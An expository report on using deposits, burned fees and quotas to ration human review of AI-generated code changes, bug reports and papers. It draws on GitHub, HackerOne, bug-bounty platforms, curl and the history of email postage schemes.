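# Bonds and stakes as a way to ration human review of AI-generated contributions

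## Why review is the bottleneck and what a bond changes

A bond is money that someone hands over with a promise or a piece of work and gets back unless the promise or work fails a stated test. Building contractors post bonds to guarantee that they will finish a building, and defendants post bail to guarantee that they will appear at trial. Some reviewers of software changes, bug reports and scientific papers now want something similar from submitters, because AI systems produce such work much faster than anyone can read it.

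Most of the evidence comes from open-source software projects and bug bounty programmes, where insiders have to judge submissions from strangers. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change. On GitHub, the largest host of such projects, a proposed change is called a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it (accept it into the code). In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products, and its staff triage the reports, sorting the real ones from the rest.

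When projects took contributions through mailing lists, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's customs, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, from February 2026, describes this effort as an imperfect filter that did not guarantee quality and kept some good people out, but meant that most contributions came from people who had engaged with the project. A pull request now takes seconds, and GitHub writes that "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

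Maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on computing clusters, once found 20 pull requests opened within 15 minutes. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, someone must read and understand each pull request, whether a person or an AI wrote it, judge whether it is correct and secure, think about who will maintain it, usually ask the sender a question or two, and get a second person to look. At half an hour each, reviewing all 20 would take ten hours. Bug reports take about as long. At the software company Elastic, a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, often including the time to set up an environment and try the attack. Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, which would take 300 to 850 hours to review, and the number of reports rose sharply in the first half of 2026.

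### How much is arriving

In September 2026, GitHub counted 110 million pull requests that began as an AI agent's draft, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and just under 275 million in September, so the number that people started themselves also grew. Merged pull requests averaged about 108 million a month over the year to September, compared with 43.2 million in GitHub's previous annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), though GitHub may have changed its definitions since then. The 2026 totals also generally include companies' private code, and GitHub did not measure quality. The totals show how fast software production is growing, but they are only a loose guide to how much unsolicited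 work volunteers receive.

GitHub also had a capacity problem, but one that was easier to solve. In October 2025 it began to expand its systems tenfold, and by February it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times the current scale, as GitHub (2026) explained in an apology for two outages. GitHub can buy more servers, but a project with four maintainers has no comparable way to add the 116 people it would need to expand thirtyfold.

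Bug bounties show the same surge. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, and Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of its AI-driven volume to February 2026. The third quarter was its busiest on record, with volume 130% above the year before and 22% above the second quarter. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, describes a tenfold rise in both signal and noise, but this is a practitioner's impression and is well above HackerOne's count.

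Some of the extra submissions are valid, so keeping them all out would not necessarily be an improvement. HackerOne (2026) reported submissions up 76% on the year in March, while the share of findings confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%, which means that real flaws were arriving faster too. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, had its own security team run AI agents, and most of the candidate bugs were wrong, duplicate or out of scope, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026). These results are compatible because the foundation was describing unfiltered output, while HackerOne was describing what senders had thought worth submitting. The agents did find real bugs, and the foundation's researchers now spend their time judging candidates instead of looking for bugs themselves.

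Some organisations have restricted intake. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, and Apple capped the number of open reports, as Ticong reported in August 2026 in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.

### The throughput constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem in one line. Let V be the number of items that need review in a given period, L the reviewer time that one item takes at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available in that period at that depth. Proper review of everything is possible only if

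V × L ≤ C.

When the inequality fails, either some items get no review or every item gets a less thorough one. Naito cites evidence of this second effect among patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

The obvious remedy is more reviewers, and here Naito has a result that is easy to prove and easy to forget. Write W for the load V × L, and suppose that it grows at a compound rate g while capacity grows in a straight line:

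W(t) = W₀(1 + g)ᵗ and C(t) = C₀(1 + at).

If capacity initially exceeds load, the two curves cross exactly once, at the time t* that solves (1 + g)^t* = s(1 + at*), where s = C₀/W₀ is the initial slack. They must cross because the logarithm of the left side grows in proportion to time, while the logarithm of the right side grows only like the logarithm of time, so the left side eventually exceeds the right for any positive g.

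With no further hiring (a = 0), multiplying capacity by κ postpones the crossing by ln κ / ln(1 + g) years. Doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years at 30% annual growth, but would delay it by only ten months at the 130% that HackerOne saw. Slowing the growth does more. Cutting g from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time remaining before overload, regardless of how long that time was.

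In the formula, a deposit that permanently deters half of all submissions has the same effect as doubling the staff, so it gains the same 2.6 years at 30% growth, or less if submitters get used to it. A bond can gain more than a fixed amount of time only if it also slows the growth in submissions.

Nobody has fitted the constraint to an institution's records, and Naito calls it "an uncalibrated hypothesis." The paper covers only fields where no mechanical check can establish that an item is correct, such as patents, court filings and peer review. Software fits only partly, because automated tests settle some questions about code without a reviewer.

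The prediction of overload depends most on the assumption that review capacity cannot compound. If capacity grows at a compound rate h at least as high as g, the overload never comes. HackerOne has managed this for a year. Lee reports that its triage throughput in October was about 2.4 times the level of a year earlier, slightly ahead of the growth in volume, thanks to more staff and automated triage of clear-cut cases. One year does not establish a trend, and some of the queue seems to have moved from triage to resolution. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) found that companies resolve critical flaws 61% faster than two years ago, yet the backlog of valid, unresolved findings grew by 131%.

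The model also leaves out the possibility that extra capacity attracts extra load. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) used GitHub's introduction of an AI code reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment. After a project adopted the reviewer, pull requests rose sharply and so did the maintainers' review workload. Human contributions later declined, while the increase in bot-generated ones persisted. Review of human pull requests became more efficient, but those from bots took longer to review and merge. In Naito's notation, raising C raised V. The evidence covers one product on one platform, but it gives some reason to expect that faster review alone will not empty the queue.

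### A project with 100 reviewer hours

A hypothetical project receives 1,000 AI-written changes a week. Its reviewers have a combined 100 hours a week, and reviewing one change properly takes half an hour. Each week, 20 of the changes (2%) have a serious defect.

Reviewing every change would take 500 hours, and the reviewers have 100, so they can review 200 changes, or one in five. If they choose at random, they will open on average 4 of the 20 defective changes. If the project accepts everything that nobody has rejected, it will accept the other 16. This generously assumes that reviewers spot the defect in every defective change they open. Five times as many reviewers could cover everything this week, but they would soon fall behind if submissions grew at all.

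Four roles recur in every scheme that tries to do better:

- The **submitter** offers the change, and may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent.
- The **reviewer** checks it, before or after the project accepts it.
- A **challenger** disputes it and asks for a judgment. Anyone can be one: a user, a rival, another AI agent.
- The **adjudicator** decides the dispute, and may be a person, a jury or a program.

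In a small project the same maintainer is often both reviewer and adjudicator, which becomes awkward as soon as money is involved.

### What happens to the money

A stake is anything of value, including time and reputation, that someone puts at risk on a claim. Suppose the project asks for $20 with each change. The $20 is a fee if the project keeps it whatever happens, and a bond, or deposit, if the project holds it during review and returns it unless the change fails a stated test. Slashing means taking some or all of a bond after an adverse decision. The project might take $5 for missing documentation and the full $20 for a serious defect. Burning means destroying a fee or a forfeited bond so that nobody gains from it. A maintainer who keeps forfeited bonds earns money by finding fault. Burning removes that temptation, but the money can no longer be used to pay reviewers.

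Every submitter pays a $20 fee, careful or not. With a $20 bond, careful submitters go without the money for a while and risk losing it to a wrong verdict, but careless ones lose it if a reviewer checks their change. In the example, reviewers check one change in five, so the sender of a defective change loses $4 on average. Enforcing the bond therefore takes some of the reviewer time that the bond is supposed to save.

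A bond shifts the burden of bad work from the maintainer to the contributor. A contributor may get credit for a change that the maintainer then has to look after, an imbalance that GitHub says long predates generative AI. The contributor also knows things that a reviewer can't easily see, such as whether anyone ran the code or even read it. With $400 at risk, someone about to open 20 pull requests in 15 minutes has a reason to check them first.

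### Fewer arrivals or better aim

A stake can help the reviewers by reducing the number of contributions they receive or by showing them which ones deserve a look. People who propose bonds often treat these as the same, but they affect the example differently. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Changes arriving | Defective among them | Defective ones reviewed | Defective ones missed | Sound changes lost |
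|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, random review | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Bond halves all submissions alike | 500 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 490 |
| Bond halves submissions, mostly careless ones deterred among the defective | 500 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 485 |
| Arrivals unchanged, stakes direct the review | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a bond halves submissions across the board, reviewers catch the same 4 defects as before, but only 6 now get through. If it deters careless submitters in particular, reviewers catch fewer than 4, and the project is safer. The number of defects caught is therefore a poor measure of whether a bond works. The number missed is a better one, but it has to be weighed against the sound changes that are never submitted. A bond that deterred everyone equally would drive away 784 sound changes a week if it cut submissions to the 200 that reviewers can handle.

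Directing review to the changes most likely to be defective loses no sound work, but reviewers need information to identify those changes. In the last row of the table, the 200 changes that reviewers open contain half of all the defects, a defect rate of 5%, compared with 2% if they chose at random. A flat $20 deposit cannot provide that information because it is the same for every change. The stakes have to differ between changes, either because submitters choose how much to stake on their own work or because a challenger has staked money against a particular change.

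## How large a deposit must be to stop careless submissions

A flat deposit can reduce the number of submissions, but it doesn't help reviewers choose which ones to open. Its effect depends on how submitters judge, at least roughly, whether their work is likely enough to succeed to be worth the cost of sending it.

### The submitter's threshold

Suppose that a company pays a reward R for each valid bug report. A submitter thinks that a particular report has a chance q of being valid, and preparing it costs c. The company holds a bond B. If the report is invalid, the company keeps the bond with probability s. It may also keep the bond on a valid report, with probability e, for instance because the submitter broke a rule about format. The submitter's expected profit is

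qR − c − (1 − q)sB − qeB,

so submitting pays when

q ≥ (sB + c) / (R + (s − e)B).

The right-hand side is the submitter's threshold, and a bond works by raising it. With a reward of $1,000, a preparation cost of $1, no slashing of valid reports (e = 0) and no bond, the threshold is 1/1,000, so a report is worth sending if it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning the reward. If writing the same report by hand took an hour worth $50, the threshold would be 5%. A bond of $52 would restore that threshold if the company kept it after every failure. Naito likewise argues that patent applicants and authors weigh the expected return against a preparation cost that AI has made small.

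The table adds what each scheme costs an honest submitter who is right 60% of the time.

| | Threshold | Expected cost of the bond or fee at q = 60% | Expected profit at q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 0.1% | $0 | $599 |
| $100 bond, kept after every failure | 9.2% | $40 | $559 |
| $100 bond, kept after one failure in five | 2.1% | $8 | $591 |
| $100 fee | 10.1% | $100 | $499 |

When e = 0, the size of the bond matters only through sB, the average cost of a failure. A company that slashes the bond for one failure in five, perhaps because it forgives honest mistakes, needs a $500 bond to get the same effect as a $100 bond slashed for every failure.

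The formula assumes that invalid work earns nothing. If a project reviews one change in five and accepts the rest unread, a worthless change would earn the reward four times in five, and a $100 bond would deter nobody. The bond would have to be about $4,000 to make sending worthless changes unprofitable.

### Bond against fee

The $100 fee has a slightly higher threshold than the $100 bond, so a fair comparison uses a $91 fee, which deters the same people as the bond. Every submitter pays that fee, while under the bond a submitter who is right 60% of the time pays $40 on average, and one who is right 95% of the time pays $5. Everyone above the threshold pays less on average under the bond, and the most reliable submitters save the most.

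This advantage comes from s − e, the difference between how often the company slashes bad work and how often it slashes good work. If e rises from 0 to 20%, the 60% submitter's expected cost rises from $40 to $52. If e equals s, the bond is a fee that the company charges at random. Outright misjudgments are worse, because the submitter of a valid report also loses the reward.

Unlike a deposit, a fee doesn't require anyone to decide whether to return it, and the institution can spend the money. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) suggests using submission fees to reward reviewers, and notes that IJCAI, a large AI conference, adopted a fee for 2026. It also concedes that even a nominal fee can shut out researchers with little funding.

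People deterred by a price may submit elsewhere. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveyed 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged a fee, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. Rejected papers move to lower-ranked journals, so a fee reduces the total demand for referees only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. In software, someone who finds a flaw in one company's product has few other buyers for it, but someone who uses an agent to open pull requests in bulk can move on to a project that asks for no deposit.

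### Choosing the amount

A designer can run the formula backwards, starting from the lowest chance of validity at which a report is worth reading. Let k be the cost of reviewing a report and v the value of a valid one to the company, which also pays R for it. Reading breaks even at q\* = k/(v − R), and the bond that puts the submitter's threshold there is

B = (q\*R − c) / (s(1 − q\*) + eq\*).

If half an hour of an engineer's time costs $50 and a valid report is worth $1,500, then q\* is 10%. The bond should be $110 if the company keeps it after every failure, and $550 if the company keeps it after one failure in five.

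These figures are based only on the company's interest. A designer who also counted the submitter's gain would want every report whose expected value, qv, covers the cost of preparing and reviewing it. This standard lowers the threshold to 3.4% and the bond to $34.

Wages understate k when the queue is full, because opening one report means leaving another unopened. If that other report would have brought the company $100 on average, k is $100, the break-even chance is 20% and the bond rises from $110 to $249. The right deposit therefore depends on how busy the reviewers are, and a fixed deposit will soon be wrong. Other factors can reduce the deposit needed. In Fourie's model, long waits already deter some authors, so the fee only has to deter the rest. Better early screening and more referees reduce it further. *The Price of Submission* also points out that a fee controls the number of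 submissions but does not ensure careful review.

Requiring a bond for each submission also gives people a reason to put more into each one, and one enormous pull request may be harder to review than five small ones. Naito expects the same response to limits on the number of submissions. The effort of writing used to keep submissions short, but AI removes most of that effort, so each one can take longer to review even if the number of submissions doesn't rise.

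The formula also uses the chance of acceptance that submitters believe they have, which may be far off. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey of authors at a major computer science conference. Their median estimate of their chance of acceptance was 70%, while the conference accepted about 25% of papers. With a $1,000 reward, a bond of $332 would deter someone who knew the chance was 25%, but someone who believed it was 70% would submit until the bond reached $2,330. A bond is therefore much better at stopping people who know their work is probably bad than people who sincerely overrate it, and users of AI tools who cannot judge the output may well be in the second group.

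### When the reward is reputation

People who write papers or contribute to open-source projects mostly work for credit, so nobody can look up R, the dollar value of acceptance to them. A $100 bond deters a hobbyist who values acceptance at $200 from submitting unless the chance of acceptance is at least 34%. For someone whose promotion depends on one more publication, acceptance may be worth $50,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%, so the bond barely affects them.

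The value of credit also depends on what else the institution accepts. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models a journal's endorsement as worth γV to an author, where V is the career value of a fully credible endorsement and γ is the share of endorsed papers that are genuine. If half of the endorsed papers are junk, an endorsement that would have been worth $1,000 is worth $500, and the threshold set by a $100 bond rises from 9.2% to 17%. The bond then deters more junk but also more sound work, which the journal needs to restore its reputation. In the model, credibility can collapse suddenly once junk passes a certain level, because genuine authors leave and their departure lowers γ further. A journal therefore has reason to act before its reputation falls, though the model does not include bonds.

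Lawford asks whether journals should ration submissions by number instead. In the model, each author has the same number of manuscripts, and the journal either charges everyone the same fee or gives each author the same quota, with equal total submissions either way. A fee lets an author submit more in an unusually good year. But authors differ in how much a given fee deters them, so some submit weak papers while others hold back strong ones. In the simplest case, with ten manuscripts each and a quota of two, the quota gives better papers on average if the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee is more than about 15% of the mean. Real differences in research budgets are probably much larger.

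Fees compare worse as AI makes manuscripts plentiful, because the fee has to rise to keep submissions down. Suppose half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the other half, and the journal can review two papers per author. Once every author has eight manuscripts, the fee that keeps submissions within that capacity excludes the more sensitive half entirely. These results are for fees, but a bond also puts a money price on a submission, so it has much of the same weakness.

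A quota also requires less judgment from authors, because they only have to rank their own papers. Lawford cites evidence from a machine-learning conference that such rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores. An author who thinks that every paper has a 70% chance can still know which is best. Quotas fail if people can submit under several names. Institutions have not settled on either approach. The preprint server arXiv limited submitters to two papers a month from October 2026, while *California Management Review* introduced fees in September after finding that its caps were not enough.

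A journal could also make authors stake the reputation they hope to gain, at no cash cost, by publishing rejected papers with their authors' names. In the survey *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 45% of respondents preferred to deter AI slop and other very poor papers even if this also deterred some legitimate ones, while 38% preferred to keep the legitimate ones.

### The precedent of email

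Requiring money or effort from people who send unsolicited work is an old idea in computing, and email was the first large test case. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that strangers attach proof of computational effort to each message. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) gives the example of ten seconds of computing per message, which would barely inconvenience someone writing to a colleague but would limit a computer to 8,640 messages a day.

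Adam Back proposed a similar scheme, Hashcash, in May 1997 without knowing of the earlier work (Back, *Hashcash*, 2002). The sender's computer runs the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of bits. The computer keeps changing the number until the result begins with the required number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the recipient can check the answer with a single hash. Including the address stops the sender from using one answer for many recipients, and each recipient keeps a list of used answers to reject repeats.

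In the terms of the formula, proof of work raises c. It is a fee that the sender pays in computing time and that nobody receives, so honest senders cannot get it back. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, leaving out mailing lists, and calculated the limit that would stop spam in two ways:

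- **Making spam unprofitable.** Spammers then charged about 0.005 cents a message, but had charged as much as 0.1 cents, and advertisers with high margins could afford that price again. At 0.1 cents, a machine that cost a dollar or two a day to run would still pay for itself unless the puzzle limited it to 2,000 messages, which means about 43 seconds each. That is 33 times normal use, or only 8 times after allowing for spammers' faster machines.
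- **Allowing for stolen computers.** Spammers who controlled a million hijacked machines would pay nothing for the computing. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, each machine could send no more than 250 messages a day, at nearly six minutes each. That is about four times normal use.

Many legitimate senders exceed the average by more than that. Laurie and Clayton found that, among about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the daily limits would block 0.6% or 1.6%. Many people switch on their computers only to send a batch of mail, and if the limits were applied by the hour to account for this, they would hinder 5% or 13%. The scheme needed honest and abusive use to differ by several orders of magnitude, but they differed by less than one.

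A bond avoids this problem in principle because honest senders get their money back. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed an "attention bond" in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. A stranger who wants to reach someone posts an amount the recipient has set in advance. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the money or keeps it, without having to give a reason. Known correspondents go on a list and pay nothing.

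In their model, the expected loss for the sender that does the most good overall equals the cost of reading a message minus its average value to the recipient. This assumes that message values are spread evenly and that a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient. If reading costs 10 cents and the average message is worth 2 cents to the recipient, the sender should expect to lose 8 cents. The $34 bond in the bug report example follows the same logic. At the 3.4% threshold, the submitter expects to lose $33, which is the $50 cost of review minus the $17 the company expects to gain from the report.

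Recipients who set the amount for their own benefit would ask for more. In the email example, if the most valuable message is worth 50 cents to its sender after costs, the recipient gains most by demanding 29 cents, and useful messages worth less than that to their senders would never arrive. Recipients could also pretend to be interested in a subject to collect bonds from people who write about it. Loder and colleagues give reasons why recipients might still return the money: to show a sender that the message was welcome, to build a reputation that attracts others, to compete for senders who can write to only a few people, or to avoid endlessly charging each other. These reasons are weaker for a company that receives hundreds of reports from people who badly want to be paid.

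There is little direct evidence on paid email. In an experiment that Loder and colleagues cite, charging postage made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages, but recipients did not treat a stamp as a sign that a message was worth reading.

### Why email postage never spread

The money schemes ran into practical trouble. Levine (2005), in *How much money is there in e-postage?*, estimated that about 10 billion messages a day would carry a one-cent stamp. If internet providers kept most of the money and the postal bank took 10%, the bank would have $10 million a day to process those stamps and reject forged ones on another 80 billion spam messages, or about a hundredth of a cent per message.

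Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, added that refundable bonds would attract fraud, such as fake banks and tricks to lure people into sending bonded mail. A two-dollar bond would be a large part of a week's spare money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might have no bank account to pay it from. The system would also need a reliable way to identify senders, and once that existed, reputation systems could deal with spam more directly. Vanquish, a company, had a patent on refundable postage, and a participant in a mailing-list exchange with Levine dismissed it as "a complete failure." Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008), in *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, still saw promise in bonds held by an intermediary because, unlike stamps, they use the recipient's response.

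Microsoft's Bill Gates backed computational postage and promised in 2004 that spam would be gone by 2006. Clayton (2017), in *Why SPAM exists in 2017*, attributes his confidence to Penny Black, a proof-of-work scheme, and says the scheme could not have worked because spammers had more resources than honest senders. Meanwhile, most email moved to a few large providers, whose filters and reputation systems learned from enormous amounts of mail. According to a programming course on the website Nakamoto, that removed the need for Hashcash.

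Only some of these obstacles apply to bonds on bug reports or code. A bug bounty programme handles hundreds or thousands of reports a year, so it can afford an ordinary card payment on each. It can also demand a deposit without waiting for others to adopt the system, and some programmes already do. Fraud, differences in wealth among submitters and the recipient's temptation to keep the money remain problems. The lesson about computing power as a currency also applies, since the people who flood a project with AI-generated work are likely to have plenty of it.

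### Resubmitting until a noisy check accepts

Reviewers and automated tests sometimes accept bad work. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of worthless reports. With a $1,000 reward and a $1 preparation cost, each worthless report earns $49 on average, and a submitter with an AI can send as many as the company will take. To make these reports lose money on average, the bond must be at least $52 and be lost on every rejection. Overload makes careless submissions harder to deter. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes a cycle in which more submissions lead to less accurate review, which encourages more authors to submit in the hope of being accepted by chance.

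*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies this problem in open contests where anyone can submit a change to shared code and the sponsor pays for each improvement in a measured score. The score varies from run to run. In one test on a small language model, they submitted a change that only renamed a variable. A check that compared one run of the new code with one run of the old accepted it 8 times out of 20, which would have earned $8,480 at the price they set.

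A stricter check reduces such payments but cannot eliminate them. Zanolini and Le prove that if a payment rule never takes money from anyone and pays nothing on average for useless changes, then it pays nothing for real improvements either. Normally distributed noise has no limits, so a useless change will occasionally produce any set of scores that a real improvement might. A rule that pays for those scores sometimes pays for luck, and without negative payments to offset those gains, the average payment for useless changes is above zero. A sponsor who wants to pay for real work must either accept this cost or charge people for trying.

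They propose charging a fee equal to what luck earns per attempt. The sponsor uses one set of runs to decide whether to accept a change and a fresh set to decide how much to pay, because the runs that got it accepted are likely to be flattering. The fee is then

b = pλσ / √(2π),

where p is the chance that a useless change passes, λ is the price per unit of improvement, and σ is the standard deviation of the gain measured on the fresh runs. The factor σ/√(2π) is the average gain that pure noise produces when the sponsor counts losses as zero.

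In the simulation, a useless change passed 15.9% of the time, and the fee was $61.78 per submission. Someone who submitted 100 useless copies made $16,707 when the sponsor based payment on the same runs that decided acceptance. They made $6,172 when the sponsor used fresh runs to set payment, and about zero when it also charged the fee. Honest participants paid an average of $124 in fees and earned $1,005.

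If the sponsor refunds the fee on acceptance, the fee becomes a bond that the submitter loses when a change is rejected. The bond has to be larger, at $73.46, because the sponsor keeps it less often. Zanolini and Le prefer the version without a refund because they can also prove that, at about twice the basic fee, nobody gains by splitting one improvement into several pieces to get more chances at a lucky score. They also reject recovering undeserved payments later from a deposit, because this would be costly and a participant could walk away and return under a new name.

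The guarantee requires independent, normally distributed errors, honest verifiers, a fixed price per unit of improvement and a known upper limit on the noise. It holds only on average, and the prize fund ended below zero in 35% to 42% of the simulated contests. The limit on noise is the weakest assumption, because participants write the code and can make its results noisier. Useless changes that were twice as noisy as planned made a profit of $10,036 despite the fee. Setting the fee for the noisiest code that Zanolini and Le measured would raise it to about $422 per submission, and honest participants would then pay 84% of their average earnings in fees.

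## Deposits and burned fees in bug bounty programmes

Four organisations that run bug bounties for blockchain software already ask for money before they accept a report. Cantina and Sherlock, which run bounties for other companies, take deposits. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* sets out its terms in detail, and Sherlock summarises its own on its website. The Ethereum Foundation and Jump Crypto make submitters burn a fee. Jump Crypto introduced its fee in October 2026 for reports about Firedancer, its software for the computers that process transactions on the Solana blockchain, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*.

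| | Amount | Refund | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantina | Each bounty sets its own; $100 in Cantina's example | Yes, except for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, deliberately inflated severity and repeated abuse | To deter such reports and encourage better ones |
| Sherlock | Each bounty sets its own; most require a deposit | Never for flaws that were publicly known or that an earlier audit reported | To discourage spam |
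| Ethereum Foundation | A "small" amount of ether, Ethereum's currency | Never | To prevent spam |
| Firedancer | 1 SOL (Solana's currency), about $100 | Never | To stop speculative reports and relieve engineers |

Researchers in this field generally have a cryptocurrency wallet already, so bounty programmes can easily collect small sums from strangers abroad. This would be harder for most software projects.

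### Deposits at Cantina and Sherlock

Cantina returns the deposit for a valid report and also for a sincere one that turns out to be wrong. This protects honest researchers but weakens the deterrent. If Cantina kept the deposit for one failed report in ten, a $100 deposit would cost the sender of a bad report $10 on average. With a $1,000 reward and a $1 preparation cost, the minimum chance of success that makes a report worth sending would rise only from 0.1% to 1.1%. People who send obvious junk in bulk would lose far more, but the deposit would do little to deter someone who sincerely believes a chatbot's mistaken analysis.

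The rule on severity puts a researcher's deposit at risk if they deliberately exaggerate how serious a flaw is. A researcher who calls a trivial flaw critical may be hoping for a larger reward, and also gets attention sooner because staff have to look at critical reports first. The rule makes severity labels more reliable, which helps reviewers choose what to open.

Cantina's rule on AI is harder to defend. Cantina can keep the deposit if a report is clearly the work of a language model, just as it can for low effort. How a report was written was once a fair guide to whether it was worth reading, but it is becoming a poor one as good researchers use the same tools. The Ethereum Foundation, by contrast, publishes instructions for AI agents that help people with their reports, including a checklist for confirming that a flaw is real.

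At Sherlock, senior auditors check each report and propose a verdict, but the customer makes the final decision. The customer also pays the reward, so it saves money by rejecting a valid report. To limit this temptation, Sherlock's platform rules forbid customers to call a flaw known or a duplicate without clear evidence that it was publicly available before the report arrived. If such evidence exists, the researcher loses the deposit, even if the flaw is real. Researchers therefore have a reason to search old audits before they submit. This is sensible, because the search takes them less time than a reviewer would spend investigating a flaw the customer already knows about.

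### Burned fees at Ethereum and Firedancer

The Ethereum Foundation's form accepts a report only after the submitter has burned the fee, so the foundation's only gain from rejecting a report is the reward it saves. Its *bug bounty* page lists rewards of up to $2,000 for a minor flaw and up to $1 million for a critical one.

Besides paying the fee, submitters must, for most targets, demonstrate the attack from start to finish, either on a small private copy of the network or in a reproducible test of how the software updates its records. Testing one component in isolation is not enough, because it leaves out defences elsewhere in the system. The Ethereum Foundation warns it will discard inadequate reports without replying. It also says a large increase in reports has lengthened its response time to several days.

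Firedancer's fee followed an audit contest that ran from 9 April to 9 May 2026, in which researchers competed for shares of a $1 million prize fund by finding flaws. According to 吳, 162 researchers sent 809 reports, which identified 127 distinct security issues. Almost half of the valid reports were duplicates, so roughly 250 reports were valid and 560 were invalid. The queue of unprocessed reports peaked at 299, and the time engineers spent on invalid ones delayed fixes for important bugs. Ishan Bhatt, a researcher at Jump Crypto, said that AI had made bugs easy to find but that judging them still took a lot of work.

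The contest already required a runnable proof of concept and an identity check, according to its listing on the host platform, Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026). It still received hundreds of invalid reports, which suggests that people with AI agents can now produce a proof of concept without much difficulty, or that many of the proofs demonstrated something harmless.

A $100 fee on each of the 809 reports would have cost researchers about $81,000, or 8% of the prize fund. With that fee, a report of a flaw that would earn $1,000 is worth sending only if it has at least a 10% chance of success. For the top reward that Jump Crypto now offers, $300,000, the chance needs to be only about one in 3,000. A flat fee therefore deters speculation about minor flaws but has almost no effect on speculation about critical ones, which are the most dangerous for reviewers to ignore. A fee that rose with the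 claimed severity would correct this and also discourage exaggeration.

Jump Crypto burns the fee even when a report is a duplicate. Duplicates also take up reviewers' time, and the charge gives researchers a reason to look for flaws that others are likely to miss. But researchers can't see the queue, so they can't know whether someone has already reported a flaw. At the contest's rate of duplication, a researcher who reported only real flaws would still burn about $200 for every reward if the bounty paid only the first finder. The rate is probably lower outside a contest, where fewer people search the same code in the same month. Under its earlier terms on Immunefi, Firedancer had to treat a report as valid unless it could prove that the issue was already known.

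The new submission platform also limits each report to 3,000 characters, or about 500 words. The fee is meant to reduce the number of reports, and the limit stops people from responding to the fee by writing longer reports.

None of the four organisations appears to have published figures from before and after it introduced its charge, so the effect on the number and quality of reports is unmeasured. Firedancer's figures will be hard to interpret even if they are published, because Jump Crypto introduced the new platform and the character limit at the same time as the fee. It also doubled rewards until 20 November, or tripled them for flaws in Alpenglow, Solana's new voting system. The contest is a poor baseline too, since a large prize and a deadline attract a burst of reports. The Ethereum Foundation likewise varies its rewards around a network upgrade called Glamsterdam, sometimes doubling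 them. Cantina could learn the most, because some of its bounties require a deposit and others don't. It could ask a random selection of willing customers to introduce a deposit, then compare their results with those of the rest.

### Why curl stopped paying instead

The fullest public record of a bounty programme under pressure comes from curl, which considered charging for reports but decided to end its rewards instead. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that the tool has about thirty billion installations.

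The bounty began in April 2019 and was a success for several years. It paid about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one, and in later years most of the money came from a sponsor. Of the 477 reports that Stenberg counted in *curl bug-bounty stats*, 73 (about 15%) led to confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of reports in the first half of 2025 were genuine and about 20% were obvious AI slop. Three or four members of the seven-person team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so a single false one could take up to 12 hours of the team's time. HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad reports, but newcomers could open another account.

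People repeatedly suggested that curl charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was proper. In July 2025, Stenberg agreed that this would probably slow the flood of reports a great deal, but called it "a rather hostile way" for an open project to behave. Neither curl nor HackerOne had the means to collect the money. In January 2026, he added that charging people in many countries is complicated, that disputed payments and refunds create work, and that a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule out a future fee.

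Most of these objections are about administration, and a platform could remove them by handling the deposits itself, as Cantina does. That would not help people who can't or won't pay. Ending the rewards was also much simpler for a small team with no one to manage payments, because it took one announcement.

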